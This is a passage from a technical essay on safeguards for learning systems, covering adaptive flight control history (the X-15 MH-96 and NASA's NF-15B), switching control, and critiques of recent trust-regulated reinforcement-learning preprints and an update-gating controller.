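To learn the right parameters, the controller needs signals that keep varying in enough different ways. The formal condition is persistent excitation. If φ is the list of signals that multiply the parameters, then for some fixed α above zero, every stretch of time of a certain length must satisfy:

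Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI

The signals must repeatedly cover every direction in the space of parameters. In the example, φ always points in one direction, (−1, 1), so the data determine the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ but not the value of either one.

Annaswamy and Fradkov report that excitation that is strong enough relative to the largest disturbance also keeps the original adaptation rule stable without any of the repairs. To create that excitation, an engineer may have to vary the inputs to a system that is running smoothly, just as a maintenance robot might have to try different repairs on healthy pumps. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as dual control. A controller has to probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable, but too much of either interferes with the other.

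An adaptive controller can keep its output on target without ever finding the true parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude that in real-time use, engineers should aim to guarantee safe behaviour before learning is complete, because the controller may never finish learning.

### Choosing among ready-made controllers

Another approach keeps each controller's parameters fixed. The engineer prepares several candidate controllers, and a supervisor uses the recorded data to choose which one runs. Stephen Morse developed rules for switching between them, and Michael Safonov developed unfalsified control, in which a candidate stays eligible until the data provide evidence against it.

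Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon explain that the method scores every candidate on how it would have performed, without first using it to control the system. Suppose a candidate computes its correction as u = K(r − y), where r is the target and y is the measured output. If the recorded values are u = 6 and y = 2, a candidate with K = 3 would have produced that correction if the target had been 4, and one with K = 2 if it had been 5. The supervisor can therefore use the same record to test both, each with its own imaginary target. It then scores each candidate by how large the errors and corrections were compared with that target.

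The method's safety depends on the choice of score. A score that counts only output errors can miss instability. In some systems, a controller can hold the output on target by applying corrections that double every second, and the score stays excellent until the motor reaches its limit and control is lost. Stefanovic and Safonov (2008), in *Safe Adaptive Switching Control*, call a score cost-detectable if, for any system, the score of the controller the method settles on stays bounded if and only if the recorded data show no sign of instability. Because this must hold for any system, no model of the system is needed.

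The supervisor also needs hysteresis: it should switch only if another controller's score is better by a set margin. Suppose scores can only get worse over time, the margin is 1, and one of four candidates never scores worse than 10. The supervisor then replaces a controller only after its score has worsened by more than 1 since it was appointed, and never appoints a controller whose score is worse than 10. It can make at most 44 appointments, after which the choice is final. If the score is cost-detectable, the final choice is stable.

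The resulting guarantee is that adaptation can never cause instability as long as at least one candidate can stabilise the system (Wang, Paul and colleagues, *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*). *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, by Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov, extends the approach to a continuous range of candidates. The guarantee fails without a suitable score, and *Safe Adaptive Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2011) discusses switched systems that are unstable even though a good candidate is available.

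This result is stronger than what the repairs offer because it doesn't depend on a model that resembles the machine. But it only describes what happens eventually. A destabilising candidate might run long enough to crash an aircraft before the data rule it out.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. In flight, the air pressure on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing to about 90 kilopascals, so the same deflection could barely move the plane at one moment and jerk it violently at another. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

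NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. A filter measured the size of the oscillation, and the controller adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. Because the controller found the stability limit by running close to it, it did not need air-pressure readings or a detailed model of the plane.

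Over 65 flights, the MH-96 gave nearly the same response in almost all conditions, and it helped most during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. NASA also recorded two faults. The pilot's stick movements could register as oscillation, which lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. At other times the gain rose past the critical level, and mechanical slack and electrical limits then made the plane's motions grow instead of settling. A control surface already moving at its top speed lags behind its commands, which makes a high gain more dangerous.

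On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only loss of a crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight to the second. One minute after launch, an experiment in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the nose slowly drifted to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the plane in thin air, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. His main attitude display was in a rarely used mode, and he seems to have responded as if it were in the normal one. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble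 but kept telling him the flight looked good.

At 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. The plane came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go, and within another 17 seconds the plane was breaking up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from these oscillations destroyed the plane, and that the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the controller. They add that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Engineers also knew that its gain rose to the maximum at high altitude, where the control surfaces have little effect.

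The adaptive controller therefore probably removed the last chance of recovery, though it did not start the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more weight on the controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or his recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that allows for the limits of the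 control surfaces, the simulated plane recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

They conclude from this that with modern controllers all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. The simulation can't support so broad a claim, because it tested one kind of failure and did not include the confusing display or the ground controllers' mistakes. It does show that the MH-96's method of setting the gain could not respond well to a sudden change in the plane itself.

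### NASA's learning F-15

Nearly four decades later, NASA let a neural network learn during flight in a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. In 2006 it adjusted the plane's flight control in real time while engineers simulated failures through the control system.

The engineers limited the learning at several levels. As Bosworth, a NASA engineer on the project, describes it, the learning algorithm ran on a separate processor, with adjustable learning rates and limits on the network's weights. The main control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels, which had to meet a stricter software standard. A floating limiter between the two restricted the signals the network could send to the controls. A limiter of this kind typically lets a signal change gradually but blocks a sudden jump, so fixed limits on the weights are still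 needed to contain slow drift. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* adds that the team also designed failure detection and intended the limiters to reduce the effect of wrong commands from the network.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests that simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the movable surfaces of the tail, and others that abruptly made the aircraft less stable. In early flights, the adaptive controller's learning showed promise when the simulated damage reduced stability, but it brought little or no improvement when a control surface failed. It also increased the likelihood of pilot-induced oscillations, swings that grow because the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's response. NASA then redesigned the controller to reduce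 these oscillations and reported significantly better performance in flight.

Keeping a learning controller within safe limits does not ensure that it is useful. The network's signals could stay within every limit and still make the plane harder to fly, because the limits did not cover the interaction between the controller and the pilot, where the oscillation arose.

### What carries over to neural networks

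Some of the repairs are already standard in machine learning. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every update, is the technique control engineers call leakage. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that an engineer can get the same effect by adding a term to the loss that penalizes large parameters. Weight decay also shares leakage's drawback of pulling good values towards zero along with bad ones. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) draws a broader parallel between a controller whose model omits some of the system's dynamics and a network given data unlike its training set.

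Bursting also matters for large networks, because they can rarely satisfy persistent excitation. Each example with a single output adds one direction to the sum in the condition, so even the simplest model with a billion parameters would need a billion suitably different examples in every window. A system that learns from a few thousand interactions a day gets far fewer than that. Its parameters can therefore drift in directions that recent data don't test, and the drift may show only when conditions change.

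The stability proofs mostly do not carry over to networks with hidden layers. In the simple cases, the parameters multiply known signals, so an engineer can choose an update that exactly cancels the unwanted terms in the Lyapunov function. In a network with hidden layers, parameters multiply one another. The smallest example has the output w₁w₂x. If both weights are zero, both gradients are also zero, so learning stops however large the error is. There is also no single correct pair of weights to approach. If the product should be 1, then (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) are all correct.

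Many adaptive controllers that use neural networks avoid this problem by adjusting only the last layer, and Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few proofs that cover the hidden layers. The network NASA flew in the F-15 also learned only the weights on fixed products of its inputs, so its success or failure provides little evidence about deep networks.

The theory also requires engineers to know which way a correction will push the system. If they have the direction wrong, learning increases the error, as in Ashby's example of the automatic pilot with reversed ailerons. An engineer can usually find the direction for a single gain by experiment. In a large network, the effect of a parameter on behaviour depends on all the other parameters and can reverse during training.

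Unfalsified control doesn't require such knowledge, but it does require working out from a record how each candidate would have performed. For the formula u = K(r − y), that takes one line of algebra. For a chatbot it may be impossible, because each reply affects what the user writes next, so a record of one model's conversations doesn't show how another model's would have gone. Cost-detectability is still useful for rejecting bad signals, such as the gradient norm, which can stay low long after a policy has collapsed.

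## Do reinforcement-learning agents that doubt their own learning do better?

Zhipeng Zhang and colleagues at the research institute of China Mobile, a telecoms company, published two preprints in 2026 that add a trust variable to PPO. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, one trust value scales every update. In *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each piece of experience has its own trust value. Most of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, but one test shows a large improvement.

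### From error variance to learning rate

The self-doubt agent's internal signal is the variance of its temporal-difference errors, v, over a sliding window. After each new batch of experience, the regulator updates a moving average of this variance, m, and compares the two:

m(new) = (1 − β) · m(old) + β · v

trend = m(new) − v

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average follows new readings. A positive trend means that the variance is below its recent average, which the regulator counts as improving stability. Trust, τ, then rises by a small step or falls by a larger one, but stays between 0 and 1:

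τ(new) = min(1, τ + 0.02) if the trend is above 0

τ(new) = max(0, τ − 0.05) otherwise

Zhang and colleagues made the steps unequal so that the agent would lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Trust sets a scale, c, that multiplies the base learning rate α₀:

α = α₀ · c(τ)

A fail-safe rule keeps c at or below 1 while trust is below a threshold. The rule stops the regulator from speeding up learning when trust is low, but doesn't make it slow learning down. Its effect depends on the formula that turns trust into c, and the paper gives neither that formula nor the threshold. If c equals τ, it can never exceed 1, so the rule has no effect.

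This mechanism adapts the learning rate, although the paper presents it as a decision about whether the agent should learn at all and says that this sets it apart from ordinary adaptive learning rates. In the terms used here, the mechanism throttles learning, and freezes it only if c reaches zero.

### What the rule counts as improvement

The rule can reduce trust when nothing is wrong. Suppose the error variance is 4 at every update and β is 0.1. In the published algorithm the moving average starts at 0, so it rises to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08 and continues toward 4. The trend is therefore negative at every update, and trust falls from 1 to 0 in 20 updates. Starting the average at 4 would not help, because the trend would be 0 and the rule lowers trust in that case too.

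A spike in the variance can have the opposite effect. Suppose the variance and its average are both 1, trust is 0.5, and one reading jumps to 101. Trust drops to 0.45, but the spike also raises the average to 11. Each later reading of 1 is then below average and raises trust by 0.02. Three updates after the spike, trust is 0.51, higher than before it, and after 28 updates trust reaches 1.

The variance also depends on the size of the rewards. HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner in most of these experiments, earns more the faster it runs. If it learns to run twice as fast and its prediction errors double, their variance quadruples. Unless the training software rescales the rewards, the regulator will respond to this improvement as if learning had become unstable.

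### When trust cannot recover

With steps of +0.02 and −0.05, trust holds steady only if the gains balance the losses. If p is the share of updates that look like improvements, the balance point is:

0.02 · p = 0.05 · (1 − p), so p = 5/7, or about 71%

While an agent is learning quickly and its errors are shrinking, the share of variance readings below average might exceed 71%. Once training settles, the variance will fluctuate around its average. If half the readings are below average, trust changes by an average of 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.015 per update and falls from 1 to 0 in about 67 updates. It then averages about 0.03 if the readings are independent. If c equals τ, the agent will keep learning at only about 3% of its base rate even though its training is stable.

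Real variance readings often include many low values and a few very high ones, which helps trust somewhat. In an exponential distribution, a common example, 63% of readings are below the mean. Trust still falls, because 71% would have to be below the mean to keep it steady, but it takes about 170 updates to reach zero. If one reading in ten is a spike and the other nine are below average, trust rises by an average of 0.013 per update. The rule uses only how often the variance is above average, not how far above, so learning can stop because of frequent tiny rises but not because of rare enormous ones.

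An agent whose learning rate has reached zero may never start learning again. Its predictions no longer improve, so its error variance stops falling steadily and only random fluctuation can raise trust. Each small gain soon disappears because half the readings are below average. Learning would restart properly only if the environment became steadily less noisy or a person reset the trust variable.

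The rule can also slow learning at the wrong time. While the maintenance robot's vibration sensor was stuck at "smooth", the error variance would stay below its moving average and trust would climb to 1. When a technician fixed the sensor, the rewards would vary again and the error variance would jump. The regulator would then cut the learning rate just as the robot began to receive correct data.

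All of this follows from the published formulas, and the software behind the experiments may behave differently.

### Equal or unequal steps

Zhang and colleagues say that unequal steps keep trust from getting stuck. They compared their rule with a version that raises and lowers trust by the same amount, 0.03, and report that trust in that version collapsed and stayed low even after the instability had passed.

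The arithmetic suggests the reverse. With equal steps, trust holds steady when 50% of updates look like improvements, compared with 71% for unequal steps. Equal steps make every rise larger and every fall smaller, so given the same starting value and readings, trust can never be lower than it would be with unequal steps.

The claim could still be true if trust affects the readings. Higher trust allows larger updates, which could destabilise learning and produce more bad readings. A plot of trust over time in both versions would show whether this happened, but the paper's table for this comparison contains only returns (total rewards per episode), which do not show whether trust became trapped in either version. With unequal steps, the average return was higher (61.59 against 29.61) and one of five runs failed, against two of five with equal steps, but the worst run was lower (−26.29 against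 −10.00).

### Five runs with noisy rewards

In the first version of the paper, the main experiment trained agents on HalfCheetah for 120,000 steps, with five runs per method, while corrupting rewards with a probability of 0.5. A run counted as a late failure if its return stayed below zero in the final evaluations. The paper also reports the average of the worst 20% of runs, which with five runs is the worst one.

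| Agent | Average final return | Worst run | Late failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −6.30 | −15.90 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO with a learning-rate schedule | 13.41 | −5.82 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO with an adaptive learning rate | 29.50 | −6.81 | 2 of 5 |
| Self-doubt agent that cannot regain trust | −43.91 | −242.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Full self-doubt agent | 61.59 | −26.29 | 1 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last result as a 50% reduction in failures compared with the best alternatives, but the difference is one failed run in five rather than two. If two methods both fail in 30% of runs, the first will fail less often than the second in more than a third of comparisons with five runs each. To reliably tell a true failure rate of 20% from one of 40%, they would have needed about 80 runs of each method.

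The difference in average return is also uncertain. The full agent led the adaptive learning rate by 32, but its returns varied so much between runs that this lead is only about 0.6 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Its worst run was worse than plain PPO's, so the experiment provides no evidence that self-doubt protects against the worst outcomes.

The agent that could not regain trust had the worst average, but one run, at −242.04, caused almost all of the loss. The other four runs average about 5.6, which is better than plain PPO. A frozen policy can't get worse, so the agent in that run may have learned something bad and then lost the ability to unlearn it. This would be a good reason to let trust recover, but the evidence is only one run.

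The returns were also very low for this task. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, plain PPO averaged 804.6 on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps with milder corruption. The agents in the self-doubt experiment had barely learned to run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a regulator can protect a policy that already works.

In another experiment in the same paper, the regulator made the agent perform worse when the noise was steady. Without the regulator, the agent had an average return of 127.41 and failed in one run of five. With a strong version of it, the average fell to 88.52 and the agent failed in two. The unregulated agent's return was also about twice that of the full self-doubt agent in the main experiment. The authors accept that regulation can reduce performance somewhat when the noise doesn't change, and describe their method as a safety measure, not a way to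 raise returns.

The regulator looked more useful when the probability of corruption rose from 0.2 to 0.6 during training. The average return barely changed, from 18.63 without the regulator to 21.39 with it, but the worst run improved from −41.69 to −0.04 and late failures fell from two runs to one. This is what one would expect from a safety measure, but it again depends on one or two runs, and the worst runs in the main experiment were worse with the regulator.

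A simpler method, PPO with a limit on how far each update can move the value estimate, came fairly close to the full agent. It averaged 41.69, with two late failures and a worst run of −20.30. The paper also reports no late failures for the self-doubt agent on two other simulated tasks, but it gives no results for an unregulated agent on those tasks.

### Recovery from a deliberate collapse

A second version of the paper contains a better-designed experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent normally and selected 23 saved states with high returns. From each state, they continued training with and without the regulator while disturbing the learning signal. They then removed the disturbance and measured how well the agents recovered. Starting both agents in each pair from the same state removes many of the differences between training runs.

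The disturbance acted on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent's average choice in that situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The experiment reversed the sign of each advantage with probability p, so the average signal became:

average signal = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.3 the average still points the right way, at 40% of its normal strength. At 0.5 it is zero. At 0.7 it points the wrong way, so the agent learns to avoid its best actions.

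Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured how much damage this does to PPO agents without a self-doubt regulator. They did 120 runs on two simulated walking tasks, each after a million steps of normal training. At p = 0.3 the effect was weak or inconsistent. At p = 0.7, after another million steps, both agents had lost about 98% of their return, and the one-legged Hopper's return had dropped from about 3,150 to 49. The policy kept changing throughout and the parameters did not diverge, so a regulator that checked only whether updates continued and stayed finite would not have prevented the damage.

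The self-doubt regulator made little difference to recovery. The regulated agent had the higher final return in 13 of the 23 pairs, and the plain agent in 10. On the measure of recovery, the regulated agent did better in 12 pairs and the plain agent in 11. If the regulator had no effect, it would still win at least 13 pairs about one time in three, and at least 12 half the time. It would have needed about 17 wins to make chance an unlikely explanation. Even 17 might not have been enough, because all the saved states came from one training run and neighbouring states probably behave alike.

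In the second version's experiments, the regulator responds to falling returns rather than error variance, so they do not test the mechanism that the formulas describe either. Falling returns are a reliable warning here only because the disturbance leaves the rewards intact. The paper's main argument for error variance is that it still works when outside feedback is unreliable, and these experiments provide no evidence for that.

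### Deciding which experiences to trust

A single trust value slows all learning, including learning from reliable data. If one pump's sensor has a loose wire, the maintenance robot also learns more slowly about every other pump. *Learning to Trust Experience* tries to avoid this by estimating how reliable each experience is.

Zhang and colleagues define the problem by three conditions. First, each experience is either reliable or misleading, but the learner is never told which. Second, a misleading experience can look exactly like a rare true one. Third, what the learner has learned affects what it experiences next. For example, if a few false readings teach the robot that tightening damages pumps, it will stop tightening them and never collect the readings that would correct the error.

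They argue that under these conditions an algorithm that relies only on momentary signals, such as the reward, the loss or the gradient norm, can settle on false beliefs. This is because consistently false feedback looks more reliable than feedback that is right on average but has large random errors. They offer this as an intuition, not a formal proof, and propose looking at slower patterns in the learner's own behaviour.

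However, those patterns come from the same data. In one hypothetical factory, extra oil makes pumps run more smoothly and the sensor reports this correctly. In another, extra oil makes pumps run roughly, but a faulty sensor gives the same readings as in the first. Two identical robots, one in each factory, would receive the same numbers, make the same updates and reach the same level of trust, so they could not use any internal signal to tell which factory they were in.

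The paper accepts part of this limit by making no claim about an adversary that adapts to the learner, because the learner's behaviour might then carry no information about which feedback is reliable. The method can work only if misleading feedback disturbs learning in a way that sound feedback does not, and only experiments can show whether it does.

The regulator looks for such disturbances with three measurements:

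- **Policy drift** is how much the policy's action probabilities change from one update to the next.
- **Action consensus** is how consistently the policy prefers the same action in a given situation.
- **Entropy variance** is how much the policy's entropy fluctuates over time.

Every 1,000 steps, the regulator takes these measurements over the last 50 updates and fits a statistical model that divides the experiences into two overlapping clusters. It treats one cluster as stable. The trust w(u) in an experience u is the estimated probability that u belongs to the stable cluster, and it scales what the agent learns from u:

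θ(new) = θ(old) − α · w(u) · ∇L(u)

Trust is less likely to get stuck under this rule than in the self-doubt agent, because the regulator estimates it afresh from recent updates instead of adding up gains and losses. But a model that assumes two clusters will still fit two when all the data are equally good, so some sound experiences may count for less. If all the data are equally bad, some will still receive high trust.

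When Zhang and colleagues updated trust very often, it followed short-term noise and made learning less steady, while rare updates left the agent slow to respond when the feedback's reliability changed. An intermediate interval worked best, but they describe this result only in words, so it is hard to tell how carefully an engineer would have to choose the interval. They also found that learning became unstable when trust scaled the training of the value estimate as well as the policy, which means a regulator can cause instability depending on where it is connected.

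### Does trust follow the quality of the data?

In the first of three tests on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues gave each reward in the middle 40% of training a 30% chance of being replaced by a random number between −1 and 1. Average trust fell, levelled off above zero, and recovered after the replacements stopped. In the second test, they added random noise with an average of zero to the rewards, and trust settled at a moderate to high level. They conclude that the agent can distinguish misleading feedback from noisy feedback.

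The first test doesn't really involve misleading feedback. The random replacements average zero, so the average reward becomes 0.7 times the true one. Two actions worth 10 and 5 would appear to be worth 7 and 3.5, and the better action would still look better. The test shows only that the agent responded differently to two kinds of noise.

The third test did use misleading rewards, reversing the sign of every reward during the first 30% of training. Trust was low in that period and recovered once the rewards were correct. But a policy changes a lot early in training regardless of the rewards, so trust might have been low for that reason. The paper does not compare this agent with a correctly rewarded one at the same stage, or report whether trust helped the agent recover its performance.

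### The effect on returns

With rewards replaced at random 30% of the time, plain PPO averaged 804.6 on HalfCheetah and the version with trust averaged 854.4, 6% more. The worst case rose from 383.1 to 633.5. The difference in averages is smaller than its standard error if the reported spread is across the five runs.

It is unclear which results the paper's figures summarize. The paper describes them in one table as averages across runs at the final evaluation, but in another it attributes the same figures to the last ten evaluations. The worst case for plain PPO is also about three standard deviations below the average. The lowest of five numbers can't be more than two below, so the worst case must come from a larger set of results than the five final returns.

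A version that used only policy drift averaged 836.5 and had a worst case of 710.7. Adding entropy variance raised the average by 18 and lowered the worst case by 77. On these numbers, the simpler version would be the better safeguard.

The strongest result in either preprint comes from a test in which rewards were corrupt only in certain states, such as those where one of the runner's coordinates was above a threshold. Plain PPO averaged 1,054.0 and the version with trust averaged 1,914.3. If the reported spread is between runs, the gain is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A gain also makes sense here because, when the bad rewards are all in one region, a regulator can reduce what the agent learns there without affecting the rest of its learning.

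This result still comes from one task with one type of corruption. Trust never exceeds 1, so it makes learning more cautious overall, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that had a lower learning rate throughout. They also report improvements on a simulated walker and a robot arm, but do not give the returns. The regulator added only about 4% to training time, so testing it more widely would take little extra computation.

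### False labels and "epistemic lock-in"

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that false data can leave lasting damage in a network even after its performance recovers, which they call epistemic lock-in. To test for it, they trained a small ten-class classifier for 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. After that, they used correct labels. They tracked the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the network is confident, but did not use it to regulate learning.

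Accuracy on correctly labelled test data recovered to about 98%. Entropy fell quickly while the labels were false and stayed low after they were corrected. The authors interpret the lack of a rebound as a sign that the early errors still affected the network's internal beliefs.

A simpler explanation is that the network had learned the task. Training a classifier usually lowers the entropy of its predictions, and high confidence is appropriate when 98% of them are correct. The false labels were also consistent, so the network could become confident about them as easily as about correct ones. Low entropy at the end of training would be evidence of damage only if a network trained on correct labels throughout had higher entropy at the same point, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

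The second piece of evidence has the same problem. Entropy distinguished the steps with false labels from the later ones with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from the first group has higher entropy than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the false labels all came first, when entropy would have been higher anyway. If entropy fell at every step of a run with no false labels, it would separate the first 6,000 steps from the rest with an AUROC of 1. The 0.81 could therefore be due entirely to entropy falling over time.

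Lock-in may still exist. Researchers could test for it by training a second network on correct labels and comparing how confidently the two networks classify unusual 3s and 5s, or how quickly each learns the false labels when they are introduced again. If early errors have a lasting effect, the first network should make more of the old mistakes or relearn them faster. Researchers could also put the false labels in the middle of training in some runs, to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of time.

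A regulator could even help lock in what a network has learned from false labels. After 6,000 steps of false labels, the first correct ones contradict what the network has learned and cause large updates. A regulator that lowers trust whenever the learner's behaviour changes abruptly would reduce the influence of the correct labels. The paper's experiment can't show whether this happens, because the regulator was switched off.

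### Evidence from other researchers

No one seems to have released code for the self-doubt experiments or independently replicated them, and the paper does not seem to have passed peer review. The lack of code matters more than usual because the paper also omits the formula linking trust to the learning rate. Other researchers would have to guess the formula, so a failed replication might only mean that they guessed wrong.

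The idea of an agent that monitors and adjusts its own learning is older than these preprints and did not come only from this group. Anderson, Oates and colleagues applied it to agents that must cope with sudden changes in *Enhancing reinforcement learning with metacognitive monitoring and control for improved perturbation tolerance* (2006). Li's recent work on an ensemble-based agent, tested with ten runs per experiment, is related and independent, but the agent doesn't regulate learning, so the results can't confirm that throttling makes learning more robust.

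## Should a regulator slow learning, undo it or choose among results afterwards?

Agents with a trust variable respond to an alarm by slowing their learning. A regulator could instead reject the update, restore an earlier state, or let training finish and keep the best version it produced. The best response depends on what set off the alarm and on whether anyone relies on the system while it learns.

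### Slowing learning

Throttling works well against random errors. Take a single parameter θ that should be 0, and suppose each measured gradient equals θ plus an error. If the errors average 0 and have a variance of 1, θ ends up fluctuating around 0 with a variance of:

α / (2 − α)

Cutting the learning rate α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the typical deviation from 0.23 to 0.07, because more readings then contribute to each lasting change and their errors partly cancel.

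Errors that all point the same way don't cancel. If every gradient is too high by 0.5, θ settles at −0.5 whichever learning rate the regulator chooses. The lower rate only makes it take about ten times as long to get there, which is useful only if someone is looking for the fault.

### Testing each update before accepting it

Or's controller leaves the learning rate alone and gates each update with its 16-example probe. The optimizer first applies the update, which produces a candidate model. The controller then compares the candidate's probe loss, y, with ŷ, the moving average for accepted models, and accepts the candidate if the difference is no larger than a tolerance ε. Or calls this difference the innovation, a control engineer's word for the gap between a measurement and its expected value. With β for the weight of the newest measurement:

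innovation = y(candidate) − ŷ

ŷ(new) = (1 − β) · ŷ(old) + β · y(candidate), after an acceptance only

Suppose the average is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.05. A candidate with a probe loss of 0.83 passes, and with β = 0.1 the average moves to 0.803. A candidate with a loss of 2.4 fails, and training continues from the previous model with the next batch, so one corrupt batch wastes one step. If every batch is corrupt, the controller may keep rejecting updates and the model will learn nothing.

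Signals other than a probe qualify if they meet Or's three conditions. Training must not directly optimise the signal, it must stay within limits while training is healthy, and a destabilising update must move it much further than healthy training does. These conditions are sensible, but none requires the signal to respond to slow harm.

He rejects training loss as the signal because it comes from the same batch as the update, so it rises and falls with that batch's difficulty. Training software also normally computes the loss before applying the update, so any damage shows up a step late. Or reports that a rollback rule based on training loss gave frequent false alarms and late detection, though he gives no counts. Elsewhere in the paper he lists abrupt increases in training loss among the suitable signals, which seems inconsistent with his own first condition.

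### A test with gradients 300 times too large

To test the controller, Or trained two small networks for 250 steps each. One was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, which learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. The other was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which learned to predict the next character of a repeated phrase. He multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. He repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and gave the protected and unprotected runs the same starting parameters and batch order.

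In the unprotected image runs, the probe loss spiked and then recovered slowly, at speeds that varied widely between runs. The controller lowered the peak, shortened the recovery and made the runs more alike. The innovation crossed the tolerance at step 120, and rejections were rare outside the ten disturbed steps. The Transformer showed the same pattern. Because Or presents these results as curves, without a table of losses, the size of the benefit is hard to state. The controller's overhead was low. A forward pass on 16 examples takes about 4% as long as a forward and backward pass on a batch of 128, and he measured a total overhead below 4.5%.

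Much of the benefit may come from restoring the optimizer. Both networks used AdamW. With the usual settings, gradients 300 times too large make the updates only a few times larger than normal, but they also inflate the average gradient size that AdamW divides each step by. If the gradients then return to their old size, the updates at step 250 are still only about a sixtieth of their normal size. An unprotected network would have to repair the damage with these tiny updates, which could explain its slow recovery.

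Gradient clipping, a much simpler precaution that many developers already use, might have worked too. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit before it reaches the optimizer, so it would have shrunk a gradient 300 times too large. Clipping cannot repair a model once a bad update has damaged it, as Or argues, but he reports no runs with clipping, so his experiment doesn't show that the controller offers much beyond it.

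### How far the loss can still rise

Or proves that the probe loss cannot rise without limit in any one step. An accepted model can be at most ε worse than the worst accepted model before it, so after t + 1 steps:

y ≤ y₀ + (t + 1) · ε

where y₀ is the probe loss at the start. This is a weak guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.05 it allows the loss to rise by 12.5 over 250 steps, while a ten-class classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.30.

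His rules imply a tighter bound. An accepted loss is at most ŷ + ε, and the average moves only a fraction β of the way towards it:

ŷ(new) = ŷ + β · (y − ŷ) ≤ ŷ + βε

Each acceptance therefore raises the average by at most βε. Before the nth acceptance the average has risen by at most (n − 1)βε, and the nth model can exceed it by ε:

yₙ ≤ y₀ + (n − 1)βε + ε

In his paper, Or does not state the values he used for β and ε. If β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the loss can rise by about 1.30 in 250 steps (249 × 0.005 + 0.05).

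A run can reach that limit without a single rejection if the first update raises the loss by 0.05 and each later one raises it by 0.005, a tenth of the tolerance. A ten-class classifier that started with a loss of 1.0 would end at 2.30, no better than guessing. Training ordinarily lowers the loss, so a steady rise would need a cause, such as a steady supply of mislabelled examples. The gate can stop a sudden rise, but it would not stop this gradual one because the moving average follows the loss upwards.

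An engineer could add a fixed reference, for example by also rejecting any candidate whose loss exceeds the lowest average so far by more than 0.2. That would cap the total rise no matter how long training lasted.

It would cap the rise only on the probe, though. If all ten classes are equally common, 16 randomly chosen examples will leave out any given class about 19% of the time. The network could then forget that class entirely with little effect on the signal.

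### When the probe changes

A probe also goes out of date. Suppose the factory replaces its pumps, and an engineer gives the maintenance robot's regulator a new probe of 16 examples to match. The average from the old probe is 0.5, but the current model has a loss of 2.0 on the new probe. The next update lowers that loss to 1.99, but its innovation is 1.99 − 0.5 = 1.49, so the regulator rejects the update, restores the previous model and leaves the average at 0.5.

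The update after that starts from 2.0 again, so small improvements can't add up, and only an update that cut the loss to 0.55 in one step would pass. The gate would reject nearly every update just when the robot most needed to learn. A fixed reference would make this worse, since it too would come from the old pumps.

The engineer can avoid the problem by measuring the current model on the new probe and restarting the average at 2.0. The regulator then has no record that performance was once much better, so someone has to keep one elsewhere.

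Another option is to measure the current model and the candidate on the same examples every time and compare the two. This works with any probe but loses the tighter bound. Each of 250 updates could add 0.05, so the possible rise is again 12.5.

### A classifier that rewrote its own instructions

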